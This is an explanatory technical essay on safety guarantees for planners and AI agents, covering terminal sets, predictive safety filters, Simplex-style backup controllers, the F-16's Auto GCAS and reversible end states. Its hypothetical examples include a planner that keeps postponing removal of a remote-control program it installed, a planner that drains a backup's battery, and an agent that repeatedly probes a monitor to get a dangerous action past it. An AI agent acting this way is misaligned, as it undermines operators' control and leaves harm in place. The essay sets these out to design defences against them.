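Suppose a flying drone has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing at each step. If it never lands, it will eventually crash, and the chance of a crash within 100,000 steps is about 63 per cent. But if it also has a 1 per cent chance of landing safely at each step, landing is 1,000 times as likely as crashing, so the chance that it ever crashes is about 0.001. The certificate assigns a value of 0 to a landed drone, 1 to a crashed one and about 0.001 to a flying one, and on average this value doesn't rise from one step to the next.

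The constant c can also be zero if the noise fades as the system approaches its equilibrium. If the noise persists, Lyapunov conditions usually contain a similar constant. In the version Schoellig and colleagues give, V falls on average except for a constant c. This limits the system's average distance from equilibrium over a long run but still allows rare large excursions, and one may be enough to cause harm.

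Unbounded noise rules out any all-time guarantee for a system that must stay within fixed bounds. Suppose a controller brings a reactor back to its target temperature at every step, and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree then shifts it. The reactor is unsafe if it is more than 5 degrees from the target. The chance that it is unsafe at any one step is about 0.00000057. At ten steps a second, the chance that it becomes unsafe at least once in a day is about 39 per cent, and over unlimited time it is certain to become unsafe.

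A better controller can't solve this problem, because the target is already in the middle of the safe range. If the chance of harm at every step is at least some positive number p, the probability of staying safe for T steps is at most (1 − p)ᵀ, which approaches zero as T increases. A wider safe range can still make the risk negligible in practice. With a limit of 10 degrees, the chance of harm in a century is below one in a trillion if the noise follows a normal distribution that far from its average, an assumption nobody can check from ordinary operating records.

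Many all-time proofs assume that disturbances stay within a limit. Anyone judging such a proof should ask how often real disturbances exceed that limit. If the chance is at most p at each step, the chance that the assumption fails by step T is at most pT. This bound grows with T, so the guarantee again depends on the time horizon.

### What an all-time proof still assumes

Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², but its barrier function still assumes 5. At 20 m/s and 40 m from the wall, h is zero, so according to the proof the car can still stop. But it needs 50 m, and it hits the wall at about 9 m/s. The designer could have calculated h with the lowest braking rate the car might have, and the proof would then hold on any road where the car can brake at least that hard.

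A proof for all time can account for model error when the error is treated in this way, as a disturbance with a limited size. If the model is instead sometimes wrong by an unknown amount, an all-time proof gives no all-time assurance about the real system, because the bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ from the previous section approaches zero as n grows, however small the error rate ε is.

The method of Alavi and colleagues needs only a simulator, so it proves that the simulated system is safe. A benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) is even further removed from the physical system, because it replaces a quadrotor's equations with a small neural network that approximates them. Proving that the network is stable proves something about the quadrotor only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

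Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, makes a similar criticism of learned certificates and related methods. He argues that they either need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need complete and differentiable equations of motion, or don't scale to large problems. In one example, a warehouse robot finds a shortcut that its world model predicts is safe, but the model has never included the forklifts that use the shortcut.

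The proof also covers only the policy and the region that the engineer checked. If somebody pushes the system outside the invariant set, the proof no longer applies. If operators switch the controller off on day 30, the system then runs under a policy the proof doesn't cover, even though the proof had no final step. The invariant set is still useful then if another controller can take over inside it, and the next section uses such sets to restrict where a plan may end.

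The unsafe set must also include the delayed harm. Suppose an engineer proves that the pressure in the pumping station from the earlier example stays within its limits forever, even if nobody services the bearing. Because the model has no variable for bearing wear, the proof is correct for the model even though the real pump seizes on day 40.

If the engineer adds wear as a variable and puts a seized pump in the unsafe set, the same policy has no invariant set and therefore no certificate, because wear rises every day without a service until the pump seizes. This holds whether the pump would seize on day 40 or day 4,000, but a 30-day check would pass the policy in both cases.

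## Requiring every plan to end in a safe set

A pump that nobody ever services can't be proven safe for all time, but a 30-day plan can leave the pump in a state from which somebody else can keep it safe by following a known routine. If the station's staff will service the bearing on day 60 and every 30 days after that, the verifier can require at least 30 days of bearing life to remain on day 30. A plan that skips service during its 30 days would leave only 10 days of bearing life, so the verifier rejects it.

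Engineers use terminal conditions of this kind in *predictive control*, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action and then plans again from the new state. The verifier accepts a plan only if it meets two conditions:

1. Every state from step 0 to step H is safe.
2. The state at step H is in a *terminal set* F. F contains no unsafe states, and a known controller κ keeps the system inside it.

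For the car driving towards the wall, F can be the set of states in which the car has at least its stopping distance left, and κ can be full braking. The previous section showed that full braking keeps the car in this set. The car starts 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², and has a 2-second window:

| Plan | Speed at the end | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
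| Hold speed | 20 m/s | 10 m | 40 m | Reject |
| Hold speed for 0.5 s, then brake fully | 12.5 m/s | 15.6 m | 15.6 m | Accept |
| Brake fully from the start | 10 m/s | 20 m | 10 m | Accept |

All three plans pass the ordinary bounded check.

### Why an acceptable plan always exists

The terminal condition guarantees that if the controller has an acceptable plan now, it will have one at the next step too. This property is called *recursive feasibility*. To prove it, write the accepted plan as the actions a₀, a₁, …, a_{H−1}, which lead from the present state s₀ through s₁, s₂ and so on to s_H:

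1. The controller carries out a₀. If the world model is right, the system is now in s₁, which is safe because the verifier checked it.
2. Drop a₀ from the plan. The remaining actions a₁, …, a_{H−1} lead from s₁ to s_H through states that the verifier has already found safe.
3. Append the action that κ chooses in s_H. Because s_H is in F and κ keeps the system in F, the next state is also in F, and so it is safe.
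4. The new list has H actions, passes only through safe states and ends in F. It is therefore an acceptable plan from s₁.
5. The same argument applies at every later step, so an acceptable plan always exists.

In the car example, suppose the controller plans every half second and has accepted the second plan in the table. After half a second, the car is 40 m from the wall, moving at 20 m/s, and the rest of the plan is 1.5 seconds of full braking. Adding another half second of braking to the end of the plan would leave the car 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s, with exactly enough room to stop. If the planner instead proposes holding 20 m/s for the next half second, 1.5 seconds of full braking afterwards would leave the car 5.6 m from the wall when it needs 15.6 m to stop, so the verifier rejects the plan.

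The controller can choose any acceptable plan, not just the one built in the proof. The proof only shows that an acceptable plan will always exist. If planning stops, someone or something must carry out the rest of the last accepted plan and then run κ.

With a terminal condition, the window has to be long enough for the car to reach F, but it no longer has to include the crash. If F contains every state from which the car can stop, half a second is enough. If F contains only states in which the car has already stopped, a car moving at 20 m/s needs a window of at least 4 seconds, and a 2-second window would limit the car to 10 m/s.

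### The predictive safety filter

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, use the terminal condition to make an unverified planner safe. Their *predictive safety filter* receives the planner's proposed action and searches for a plan that:

- starts from the present state,
- passes only through safe states,
- ends in F after H steps, and
- has a first action as close as possible to the proposed one.

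The filter then carries out the first action of the plan it finds. If the planner's action has a safe continuation, the filter passes it unchanged.

Suppose the car is 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and the planner proposes to hold its speed for the next half second. The car would then be 35 m from the wall but need 40 m to stop. The filter instead brakes at about 2.4 m/s² for that half second, the least braking that still lets the car stop before the wall if it brakes fully afterwards.

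Schoellig and colleagues compare predictive filters with the methods in the previous section. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and barrier functions both require a description of the whole safe set in advance. A predictive filter needs only a small terminal set, because it searches for a route there from the system's current state. But it requires more computation during operation, since it must solve a planning problem at every step.

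Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that learns to swing from hanging (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees). The pendulum must stay between −60 and 185 degrees, so it can overshoot upright by only 5 degrees. The terminal set contains the states within 30 degrees of hanging with a speed of at most 30 degrees a second, and κ applies no force. The filter plans 20 steps ahead. After eight attempts, or about 30 seconds of experience, the pendulum had learned to swing up and stay within its limits. The same learning policy exceeded those limits when run without the filter.

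This terminal set is not invariant. A pendulum at 30 degrees that is moving outwards at 30 degrees a second leaves the set immediately. The filter requires only that the pendulum stay within its safety limits from then on if nobody applies any force. Planning can therefore fail at a later step, in which case the filter plans with a horizon of H − 1, then H − 2, and so on. The remainder of the last successful plan always solves this shorter problem. When the horizon reaches zero, the system is in the terminal set, and κ takes over.

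*Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) gives both versions for linear systems. The filter needs the fallback if the terminal set is merely safe, but it can replan at every step if the set is invariant.

### How the condition can fail

A designer may choose a terminal set that looks safe but has no controller that can keep the system safe from it. Suppose the rule for the car is that every plan must end at least 5 m from the wall, at any speed. The planner checks a new 2-second plan every half second:

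1. At the start, holding the speed ends 10 m from the wall, so the plan passes. The car holds its speed for half a second.
2. At 0.5 seconds, the car is 40 m away. Holding the speed for another half second and then braking fully ends 5.6 m from the wall, so this plan passes too.
3. At 1 second, the car is 30 m away. Even full braking for 2 seconds ends at the wall, so no plan passes.

The operator sees that the planner can't find a plan only half a second after the last moment when the car could have avoided the wall. The car will hit the wall at 10 m/s. Checking in advance that some controller can keep the system safe starting from any state in the terminal set would have exposed the error.

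A correct terminal set can also fail if the world differs from the model. The accepted plan that brakes after half a second leaves the car no distance to spare. If its brakes deliver 4.9 m/s² instead of 5, the car needs 40.8 m to stop and hits the wall at about 2.8 m/s. The proof of recursive feasibility fails at its first step because the car is not in the state s₁ that the verifier checked.

The usual remedy is to tighten the limits for later steps of the plan, so that small errors can't push the real system past the true limits. In the pendulum example, the plan may use only a share 1 − εᵢ of each limit at step i, where

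> ε₀ = 0 and εᵢ₊₁ = εᵢ + ε × √(ρⁱ)

Here ε sets the amount of tightening, and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the system can correct a deviation. With Wabersich and Zeilinger's values of ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, ε₂₀ is about 0.38, so at the end of a 20-step plan the pendulum must be within about 19 degrees of hanging rather than 30. The limits shrink to zero by step 58, so no plan that long could pass.

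By their theorem, for any amount of tightening, the filter keeps the system safe with a chosen probability if the model error is small enough. The theorem doesn't give the numbers for the pendulum, which they chose by running simulations. The error must also, with that probability, stay within its limit at every step for all time, which is as demanding here as in the all-time proofs.

The terminal set must also stay invariant under disturbances. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (Leeman, Köhler and colleagues, 2022) requires κ to bring the system back into the set after every allowed disturbance. If a disturbance is larger than allowed, an operator may find that no plan passes, or may see nothing wrong until the system enters the unsafe set.

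Other people and planners can also change which end states are safe. In the reservoir example, a plan must leave 50 units for the town's 10 dry days. If a farm starts taking 3 units a day from the same reservoir, the town and the farm together need 80 units. A second planner may also rely on the same 50 units for its own customers. Each planner's proof is correct for a model in which nobody else draws water, and both plans can pass every check until the dry spell begins.

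A designer can treat other users as disturbances and require enough water in reserve to cover the most they could take. With a legal limit of 3 units a day, the required reserve is 80 units. Without a limit, no reserve is large enough, so the terminal set is empty. The designer then needs an agreement that restricts the other users, and the guarantee depends on those users keeping it.

Finally, the terminal set can be so small that the filter blocks useful work. The filter then frequently changes the planner's actions, or finds no acceptable plan at the start. Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control*, name model uncertainty and short planning horizons as the main causes of excessive caution. Their filter starts with a range of possible models and discards those that measurements rule out. As the range narrows, the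 set of states from which the filter can find a plan stays the same or grows.

They also enlarge the terminal set during operation. Any state from which the filter has found a safe route to F can serve as a destination for later plans. When the planning problem is convex, as it is for many linear systems, every state between two such states can serve too. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's simulation of a weight on a spring, the enlarged set covered a large part of the possible states after 115 steps.

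### A hard condition or a price

A designer could instead penalize the planner for ending outside the terminal set. Suppose the reservoir planner earns 1 for each unit of water it sells and loses 0.8 for each unit by which the final stock falls short of 50. Selling the last 50 units earns 50 and incurs a penalty of 40, so the planner empties the reservoir. If the designer raises the penalty to 1.2 per unit, the planner leaves all 50 units. If the price of water then rises to 1.5, it empties the reservoir again.

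The shape of the penalty also matters. If the penalty is 0.1 times the square of the shortfall and water sells for 1 per unit, the planner gains most by ending 5 units short, because the first few missing units add very little penalty. Schoellig and colleagues explain that for convex problems, a large enough penalty proportional to the shortfall gives the same result as the hard condition whenever some plan can meet that condition. Designers often add a squared term to further discourage large violations.

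To know what is "large enough", the designer must know how much the planner could gain by violating the condition. This is the same as the cost test and has the same difficulty for learned planners. A limit on average harm is weaker still, because if the expected shortage may be at most 1 unit, the planner can accept a 2 per cent chance of leaving the town 50 units short.

With a hard condition, a small model error can leave the filter without any acceptable plan. Penalizing violations instead ensures that the planner always has a plan available. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) uses penalties only when the hard condition can't be met. It adds a second planning problem that permits violations but penalizes them, so it always has a solution. This solution steers the system back towards states from which the original filter can find a plan. The approach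 is sensible because the planner still can't violate the condition while an acceptable plan exists. The system may still be unsafe during the recovery.

### Clean-up that never happens

Recursive feasibility guarantees that the system *can* reach the terminal set, but the system may never go there. The controller learns to balance the pendulum upright while always keeping a plan to return it to hanging. Never carrying out that plan is harmless because the pendulum is also safe upright. But if the plan is to clean something up, and harm comes from leaving it undone, then always being able to clean up doesn't prevent the harm.

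Suppose the pumping planner installs a temporary program that can operate the station remotely. The program adds six minutes of pumping a day, and removing it costs two hours. The operators require every 30-day plan to end with the program removed, and the planner makes a new plan every day:

- On day 1, the best acceptable plan removes the program on day 30.
- On day 2, the window ends on day 31, and the best plan removes the program on day 31.
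- On day 3, the removal moves to day 32.

Every plan includes the two-hour removal, so the planner gains nothing within a plan by doing it early, and it gains six minutes for each day it waits. Every plan therefore passes the check while the program stays in place. If the operators switch the planner off on day 17, nobody carries out the removal, even though all 17 plans included it.

Computer scientists distinguish *safety* properties, which require that something bad never happens, from *liveness* properties, which require that something good eventually happens. An observer can identify the moment when a system violates a safety property, but no finite record can show that it has violated a liveness property, because the good event might still happen later. So if a rule requires the planner to remove the program eventually, an auditor who finds the program on day 1,000 can't show that the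 planner has broken the rule.

Researchers in agent foundations, who study idealised reasoning systems, call a similar problem the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose a button must be pressed at some time, and each agent in an endless sequence can press it or leave it to the next. Each agent trusts that its successor reasons correctly and will make sure that somebody presses the button, so it sees no need to press the button itself. Because every agent reasons this way, none of them ever presses it.

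*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem of Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about the logic behind such trust. If every theory in an endless series extends ordinary arithmetic and proves that the next theory is sound, then the theories can hold only in "nonstandard" number systems, which contain numbers larger than any ordinary one. In such a system, it can be true that the button is pressed at some step, even though nobody could reach that step by counting.

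A discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes agents who each pass a task to the next, with nothing in their reasoning to ensure that any of them ever does it. One proposal is to make the sequence of agents finite and let them know it, so that the last one can't pass the task on. Another is to value late actions so little that endless delay is clearly worse than acting now.

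The pumping planner keeps delaying for as long as it is deployed if its deadline moves forward whenever it makes a new plan. One participant in the discussion doubted that endless buck-passing could happen in real life, but this delay requires neither an endless future nor any theory of trust.

A fixed deadline solves this problem. If the planner must remove the program by day 30, counted from the start of the deployment, a plan made on day 2 must still remove it by day 30, and a plan made on day 30 must remove it that day. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, explains that requiring something good to happen within a set time has many characteristics of a safety property. The verifier can add the number of days left to the state and treat any state with no days left and the program still installed as unsafe. If the window ends before the deadline, the terminal set must include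 only states that leave enough time to remove the program.

Wabersich and Zeilinger's fallback has a similar effect. If the filter keeps failing to find a full-length plan, the shrinking horizon forces the system to actually reach the terminal set.

The planner may still wait until the last possible moment. In *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith study tasks in which agents must take a penalized action a certain number of times within a limited number of steps. They find that a rational agent tends to delay it. An operator who needs the program gone by day 30 should therefore set an earlier deadline, to leave time in case the removal goes wrong.

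### Safe sets for software and institutions

For a planner that signs contracts, a terminal set could be defined by the account balance. Suppose a plan ends with $20,000 in the bank and a contract that requires $5,000 a month for another 12 months. A rule that requires only a positive final balance accepts this plan, although the money runs out after four months. A better rule requires the balance to cover all remaining payments, here $60,000. If κ is the routine "pay each bill and sign nothing new", each payment reduces the balance and the total still owed by the same amount. The difference between them stays constant, like the car's distance to spare under full braking, so the set is invariant.

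This holds if no unexpected bills arrive. If the supplier can raise its price by up to 10 per cent, the balance must cover $66,000. If a court could award unlimited damages, the designer has to exclude that risk, insure against it or forbid the contracts that create it.

For software, a designer might require every plan to end with none of the planner's programs running and every password it created expired. The remaining system may still fail if the safe routine is to do nothing. For example, if it writes 2 GB of logs a day and has 100 GB of free disk space, it will run out of space and fail after 50 days. The set can be invariant only if κ includes a person or another program that deletes old logs, and the model must then cover that person or program as well.

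Didier and colleagues note that a designer can define a safe set from expert knowledge instead of a computationally demanding calculation. An institution is more likely to use expert knowledge, but the guarantee then depends on the expert's judgement. Along with the list of acceptable end states, the expert should supply a routine that states who will do what from day 31 onwards. Without that routine, nobody can check whether the set is invariant.

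Some effects, such as the false report about the relief valve, are hard to account for in the terminal set. The set would have to exclude every state in which the maintenance crew still believes the report, but few world models have a variable for the crew's beliefs.

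## Keeping a backup controller ready to take over

A terminal condition relies on a routine that takes over when a plan ends. A controller that is ready to run such a routine at any moment can also take over in the middle of a plan. In *runtime assurance*, a monitor watches an unverified planner and switches control to a *backup controller* before the planner can make an accident unavoidable. The backup controller is a simpler, trusted policy that can bring the system to safety.

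The classic design is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article. The unverified main controller normally runs the system, and a decision module determines when to switch to the backup. As *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains, engineers certify the decision module and the backup in advance, but not the main controller.

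With a backup controller ready to take over, engineers don't have to prove that the planner is safe. They must instead verify that at every step the backup can still recover from the current state. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that this proof doesn't get harder as the planner grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat it when they change the planner. This matters for planners built on neural networks too large for any verifier. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the planner itself, even with runtime assurance.

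### Why looking one step ahead can be enough

The decision module can't simply check that the next state is safe, because the system may already be past its point of no return. In the basic rule that Hobbs and colleagues give, S is an invariant set under the backup and contains no unsafe states:

1. Predict the state after one step of the planner's proposed action.
2. If that state is in S, carry out the action.
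3. Otherwise, run the backup for this step.

A system that starts in S stays there, whichever controller acts. Looking one step ahead therefore protects the system indefinitely, because an existing proof covers the rest of the recovery.

If S is too complicated to write down, the monitor can simulate the recovery instead. It allows the planner's action only if the backup could then bring the system through safe states to a small terminal set, such as the states where the car is at rest. At 20 m/s, the simulation covers about 4 seconds of braking but only one step of the planner's behaviour, so the check doesn't depend on what the planner would do later. Braking is much easier to predict than an AI system's choices.

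A simulation of the backup controller's recovery becomes less accurate as the recovery gets longer. It also checks only selected moments, so it can miss a brief safety violation between them. Engineers can shorten the simulation by verifying a larger terminal set in advance, but this may be too difficult for complex systems.

### The cost of a slow switch

The car's earlier stopping distance of 40 m assumes that the brakes respond immediately. If 0.3 seconds pass between the monitor's decision and full braking, a car moving at 20 m/s first travels another 6 m. With a switching delay of δ, the distance it needs is

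> v × δ + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.3 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 46 m

The monitor must therefore stop the planner when the car is 46 m from the wall, not 40 m. If the car starts at 50 m, the monitor must act within 0.2 seconds instead of 0.5. If it waits until 40 m, the car is only 34 m from the wall when the brakes engage, and hits it at about 7.7 m/s.

Even 46 m is too little if the planner can accelerate during the delay. At 3 m/s², the car would cover 6.1 m, reach 20.9 m/s and then need another 43.7 m to stop, for a total of 49.8 m. The monitor has to allow for the worst action the planner could take during the switch, or cut the accelerator first. It must also add the distance the car can cover between checks.

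### Black-box Simplex

The original architecture needs a backup that engineers have proved safe in advance, which is difficult for many nonlinear systems. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with a check at every step:

1. The planner proposes an action.
2. The backup proposes a list of actions that starts with the planner's action and then brings the system to safety.
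3. The decision module checks the list against the world model. The list passes only if the system stays safe while carrying it out and then repeating the last action forever.
4. If the list passes, it replaces the list in storage. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the decision module keeps the old list.
5. The system carries out the first action on the stored list and removes it. If only one action remains, the system keeps repeating it.

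A list of actions for the car might be to hold its speed for half a second, brake for 4 seconds and then keep the brakes on. If the backup's later output is useless, the car can still follow the rest of this list.

The system is safe at every step as long as the first stored list is safe, the decision module is correct and the world model is accurate. The proof is by induction, much like the one for predictive safety filters, and it holds even if the planner and the backup controller are both wrong. Some proposals for guaranteed-safe AI use this result to defend short verified windows.

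A decision module that rejected every new list would also be safe, but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove when the planner keeps full control. For this to happen, each of the planner's actions must leave some way to recover, the backup must find a recovery whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept every list that is permanently safe.

In a simulation, 15 F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks had to cross a circle. Two collided without the architecture, but with it, all 15 crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart.

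*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) takes a related approach to the certificates described earlier. It verifies a neural certificate during operation, for a limited period ahead, instead of proving it everywhere before deployment.

### When to hand over control

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three other methods. All three need a backup policy that can bring the system from surrounding states into a known invariant set within a fixed time, T_B, and then keep it there.

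*Model predictive shielding* predicts what happens if the planner acts for one control interval and the backup then takes over for T_B seconds. If the whole path is safe and ends in the invariant set, the planner acts for that interval. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

*Gatekeeper* uses the same test but tries many switching times, up to a limit T_H. It selects the latest time at which the planner can give up control and the backup can still recover. The backup takes over only if no switching time greater than zero passes.

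*Backup barrier functions* adjust the planner's action instead of switching controllers. They change it only as much as needed to keep the system in the set of states from which the backup would succeed if it started immediately.

A car approaching a level crossing shows how the methods differ. The car is moving at 20 m/s, and the crossing covers the stretch from 45 to 55 m ahead. The car may drive over it but must not stop on it. The planner wants to hold the speed, the backup brakes fully, and the monitor decides every half second:

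| Planner keeps control for | Car would stop after | Safe place to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | Yes |
| 0.5 s | 50 m | No |
| 1 s | 60 m | Yes |

Model predictive shielding tests only the half-second option, so the car brakes. Gatekeeper finds the one-second option and lets the car continue. A backup barrier function never lets the car cross, because the predicted stopping point would have to pass through the crossing to reach the other side.

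The monitor may stop a planner that could safely continue because the backup would fail if it took over too soon. Kim and colleagues call this source of caution "safety evaluation on backup". They prove that, with the same settings, gatekeeper leaves the planner in control in every state where model predictive shielding does. Gatekeeper also leaves the planner in control wherever backup barrier functions leave its action unchanged, except possibly at the edge of that region.

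They also ran two simulations, with five random starts for each method. In one, a robot must get down a corridor while a faster obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly passes through, and the backup moves the robot into a side pocket. In the other, a car drives along a clear motorway lane, and the backup moves it to a different lane.

| Method | Corridor: planner in control | Corridor: reached goal | Motorway: planner in control | Average computation per decision, corridor / motorway |
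|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% | 10.3 / 27.9 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% | 1.3 / 2.6 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% | 10.9 / 3.6 ms |
| Gatekeeper, switching times tested in parallel | 87.5% | Yes | 100% | 1.3 / 3.0 ms |

The two more cautious methods kept sending the robot back to the pocket. These scenarios suit gatekeeper, which review co-author Dimitra Panagou helped develop. They show that the difference between methods can decide whether a task gets done, but not how often that would happen in practice. If T_H is too short, or gatekeeper tries too few switching times, it behaves almost like model predictive shielding.

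Gatekeeper also has to predict the planner's actions for longer, up to 10 seconds in the corridor. If the planner departs from the prediction during that time, the check no longer applies. This is a small problem for a fixed control law, but a serious one for an AI planner that revises its plan when new information arrives. An operator could have gatekeeper check a fixed list of actions and hold the planner to it, or check one action at a time and accept more interruptions.

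Backup barrier functions can also fail by leaving the controller with no defined output. Cohen and colleagues tested one on a point that moves along a line with limited acceleration and must stay within a distance of 1 from a fixed position. At some states inside the supposedly safe set, no action satisfied all the filter's conditions. Letting the filter adjust how quickly the safety margin may shrink solved the problem in this example.

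### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used a backup of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on fighter aircraft since 2014. The human pilot takes the role of the unverified planner. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, the service had 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004 in which a pilot flew an F-16 into the ground, with 24 deaths.

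An engineer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the system constantly calculates the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and compares it with a profile of the highest ground ahead. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control once the aircraft is on course to clear the terrain.

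In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor told Airman magazine, in *Point of Recovery* (2016), that he couldn't tell at first whether the student or the system had recovered the aircraft. They worked it out later from a recording of the cockpit display.

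In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in service. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* gives the same figures as minimums.

This count of saves is strong evidence that the recovery works, but calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how often the system failed to act and how often it acted unnecessarily. The Air Force has had a similar gap in its data before. The system was fully functional by the early 1990s, but the programme stopped, and in 2003 a reviewer found that the study behind that decision had left out flying hours.

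The recovery also protects the aircraft only temporarily. A pilot who remains unconscious may need another recovery, and the fuel will eventually run out. The system gives the pilot time to wake up, which is usually enough.

### How a backup can fail

The planner can change the conditions under which engineers proved the backup safe. If the planner takes on a heavy load that reduces the car's braking from 5 to 4 m/s², the car needs 56 m to stop, including the switching delay, so a monitor that still waits until 46 m to switch acts too late.

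At the pumping station from the earlier examples, the backup might use a standby battery to close a valve. If the planner runs the pumps from that battery to gain an hour of pumping, it leaves the backup without power, even if disabling the backup is not one of its goals. The monitor can prevent this only if its model includes the battery's charge and its safe set requires enough charge to close the valve.

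If the planner and the monitor share a sensor, a single fault can affect both. If that sensor overstates the distance to the wall by 5 m, a monitor set to act at 46 m acts at 41 m, and the car hits the wall at about 7 m/s. A separate sensor for the monitor would help, but not if both controllers rely on the same wrong map.

Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed it with Lockheed Martin. If the navigation system is faulty, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It therefore checks the equipment it uses and doesn't act if it detects a relevant failure. This prevents a harmful recovery but leaves the pilot without a backup.

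The set of states from which a backup can recover may also shrink without anyone noticing. Worn brakes, for example, lengthen the car's stopping distance. Operators won't see this in a log of past interventions if the backup has not braked since the wear began. They should test the brakes regularly and recalculate the switching distance from the results.

Two backup controllers can each work correctly alone and still conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. If each danger has its own backup, the backup that avoids the ground may fly the aircraft across the airspace boundary. A combined controller can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it takes more time and money to develop.

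Finally, people may switch off a backup that interrupts them too often. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Its designers ranked their requirements accordingly, with "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" next and "prevent collisions" last.

To find out when a recovery would seem unnecessary, the designers had pilots fly towards the ground in a 1995 study and pull up when they became uncomfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that a takeover doesn't count as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would still clear the ground.

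Allowing for slow switches, sensor errors and wear makes the monitor intervene earlier, which makes nuisance interventions more likely. When the real danger is rare, false interventions can far outnumber real ones. If a monitor makes one false intervention per 1,000 hours and the danger arises once per 100,000 hours, users see about 100 false interventions for every real one. Anyone judging the backup should ask how often users have disabled it, as well as how often it has worked.

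### What a backup could be for an AI agent

Most backups for vehicles end in a state where the vehicle can stay, such as a car stopped by the side of the road. Fast fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of them could fly in separate circles until a person intervenes. This is safe only while the fuel lasts, so the guarantee again has a time limit.

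An open-ended AI agent can also be in the middle of a task that is dangerous to abandon. Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's patient records to a new database. If the operators switch it off halfway, some prescriptions may be in the old database and others in the new one, so the records may be unsafe to use even though the agent has stopped.

A backup here could be a short program that copies any new entries back to the old database and returns the hospital to using it. The monitor would allow each of the agent's actions only if this program would still work afterwards. The agent could copy records freely, but it couldn't delete the old database until a separate check had confirmed that the new one was complete and working. As in black-box Simplex, the agent could write the backup program itself if the monitor could test it reliably on a copy of both databases.

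Much of an agent's work has no such test. For example, nobody can copy a supplier to try out a negotiation. Some actions also leave no way to recover, such as publishing a harmful software package that strangers install within minutes. The backup adds no protection in those cases, so the monitor has to judge the action itself before the agent carries it out.

An agent's backup must be able to control whatever the agent has built. If the agent rewrites a pumping station's control software, a backup written for the old software may not be able to run the station. The monitor must therefore limit the agent to changes that the backup can handle. Operators could use another AI system as a more capable backup, but it might make mistakes of its own. Black-box Simplex can tolerate those mistakes only because it checks every proposed recovery against an accurate model of the system being controlled.

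The operators must also decide when the agent gets control back. Auto GCAS returns control automatically, which is reasonable because the pilot also wants to avoid a crash. An agent that searches for ways past the monitor could use each return to try again. If the monitor misses one dangerous action in 1,000, and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 1,000 different dangerous actions has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one past the monitor. After a serious intervention, the backup should therefore stay in control until a person has reviewed what happened. The agent also shouldn't have permission to change the backup, the monitor or the records that the monitor reads.

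## Requiring that the end state be reversible

Terminal sets and backup controllers both require someone to describe the states that a known routine can keep safe. This may be impossible for a planner that rewrites software, moves money and hires contractors. But operators usually know one acceptable state, the one in which the deployment began. They can therefore require every plan to end in a state from which someone can still return to the starting state or reach one that is as good.

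Requiring a reversible end state is weaker than requiring an invariant terminal set. Returning to the starting state doesn't help if that state was already heading for harm, and the ability to return prevents harm only if somebody uses it. The pumping planner in an earlier section could always have removed its temporary program, but never did.

### By whom, by what means, how fast and at what cost

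A *recoverable state* is one from which a named party, with stated means and in a stated time, can restore safety. Changing the party, the means or the time can change whether a state is recoverable. Suppose the pumping planner has skipped the bearing service, so the pump will seize on day 40. If the station's mechanics have a spare bearing and can fit it in a day, the state on day 30 is recoverable. If delivery of a bearing takes 21 days, they have to order it by day 18, so the state on day 30 is not recoverable, even though the pump is still running.

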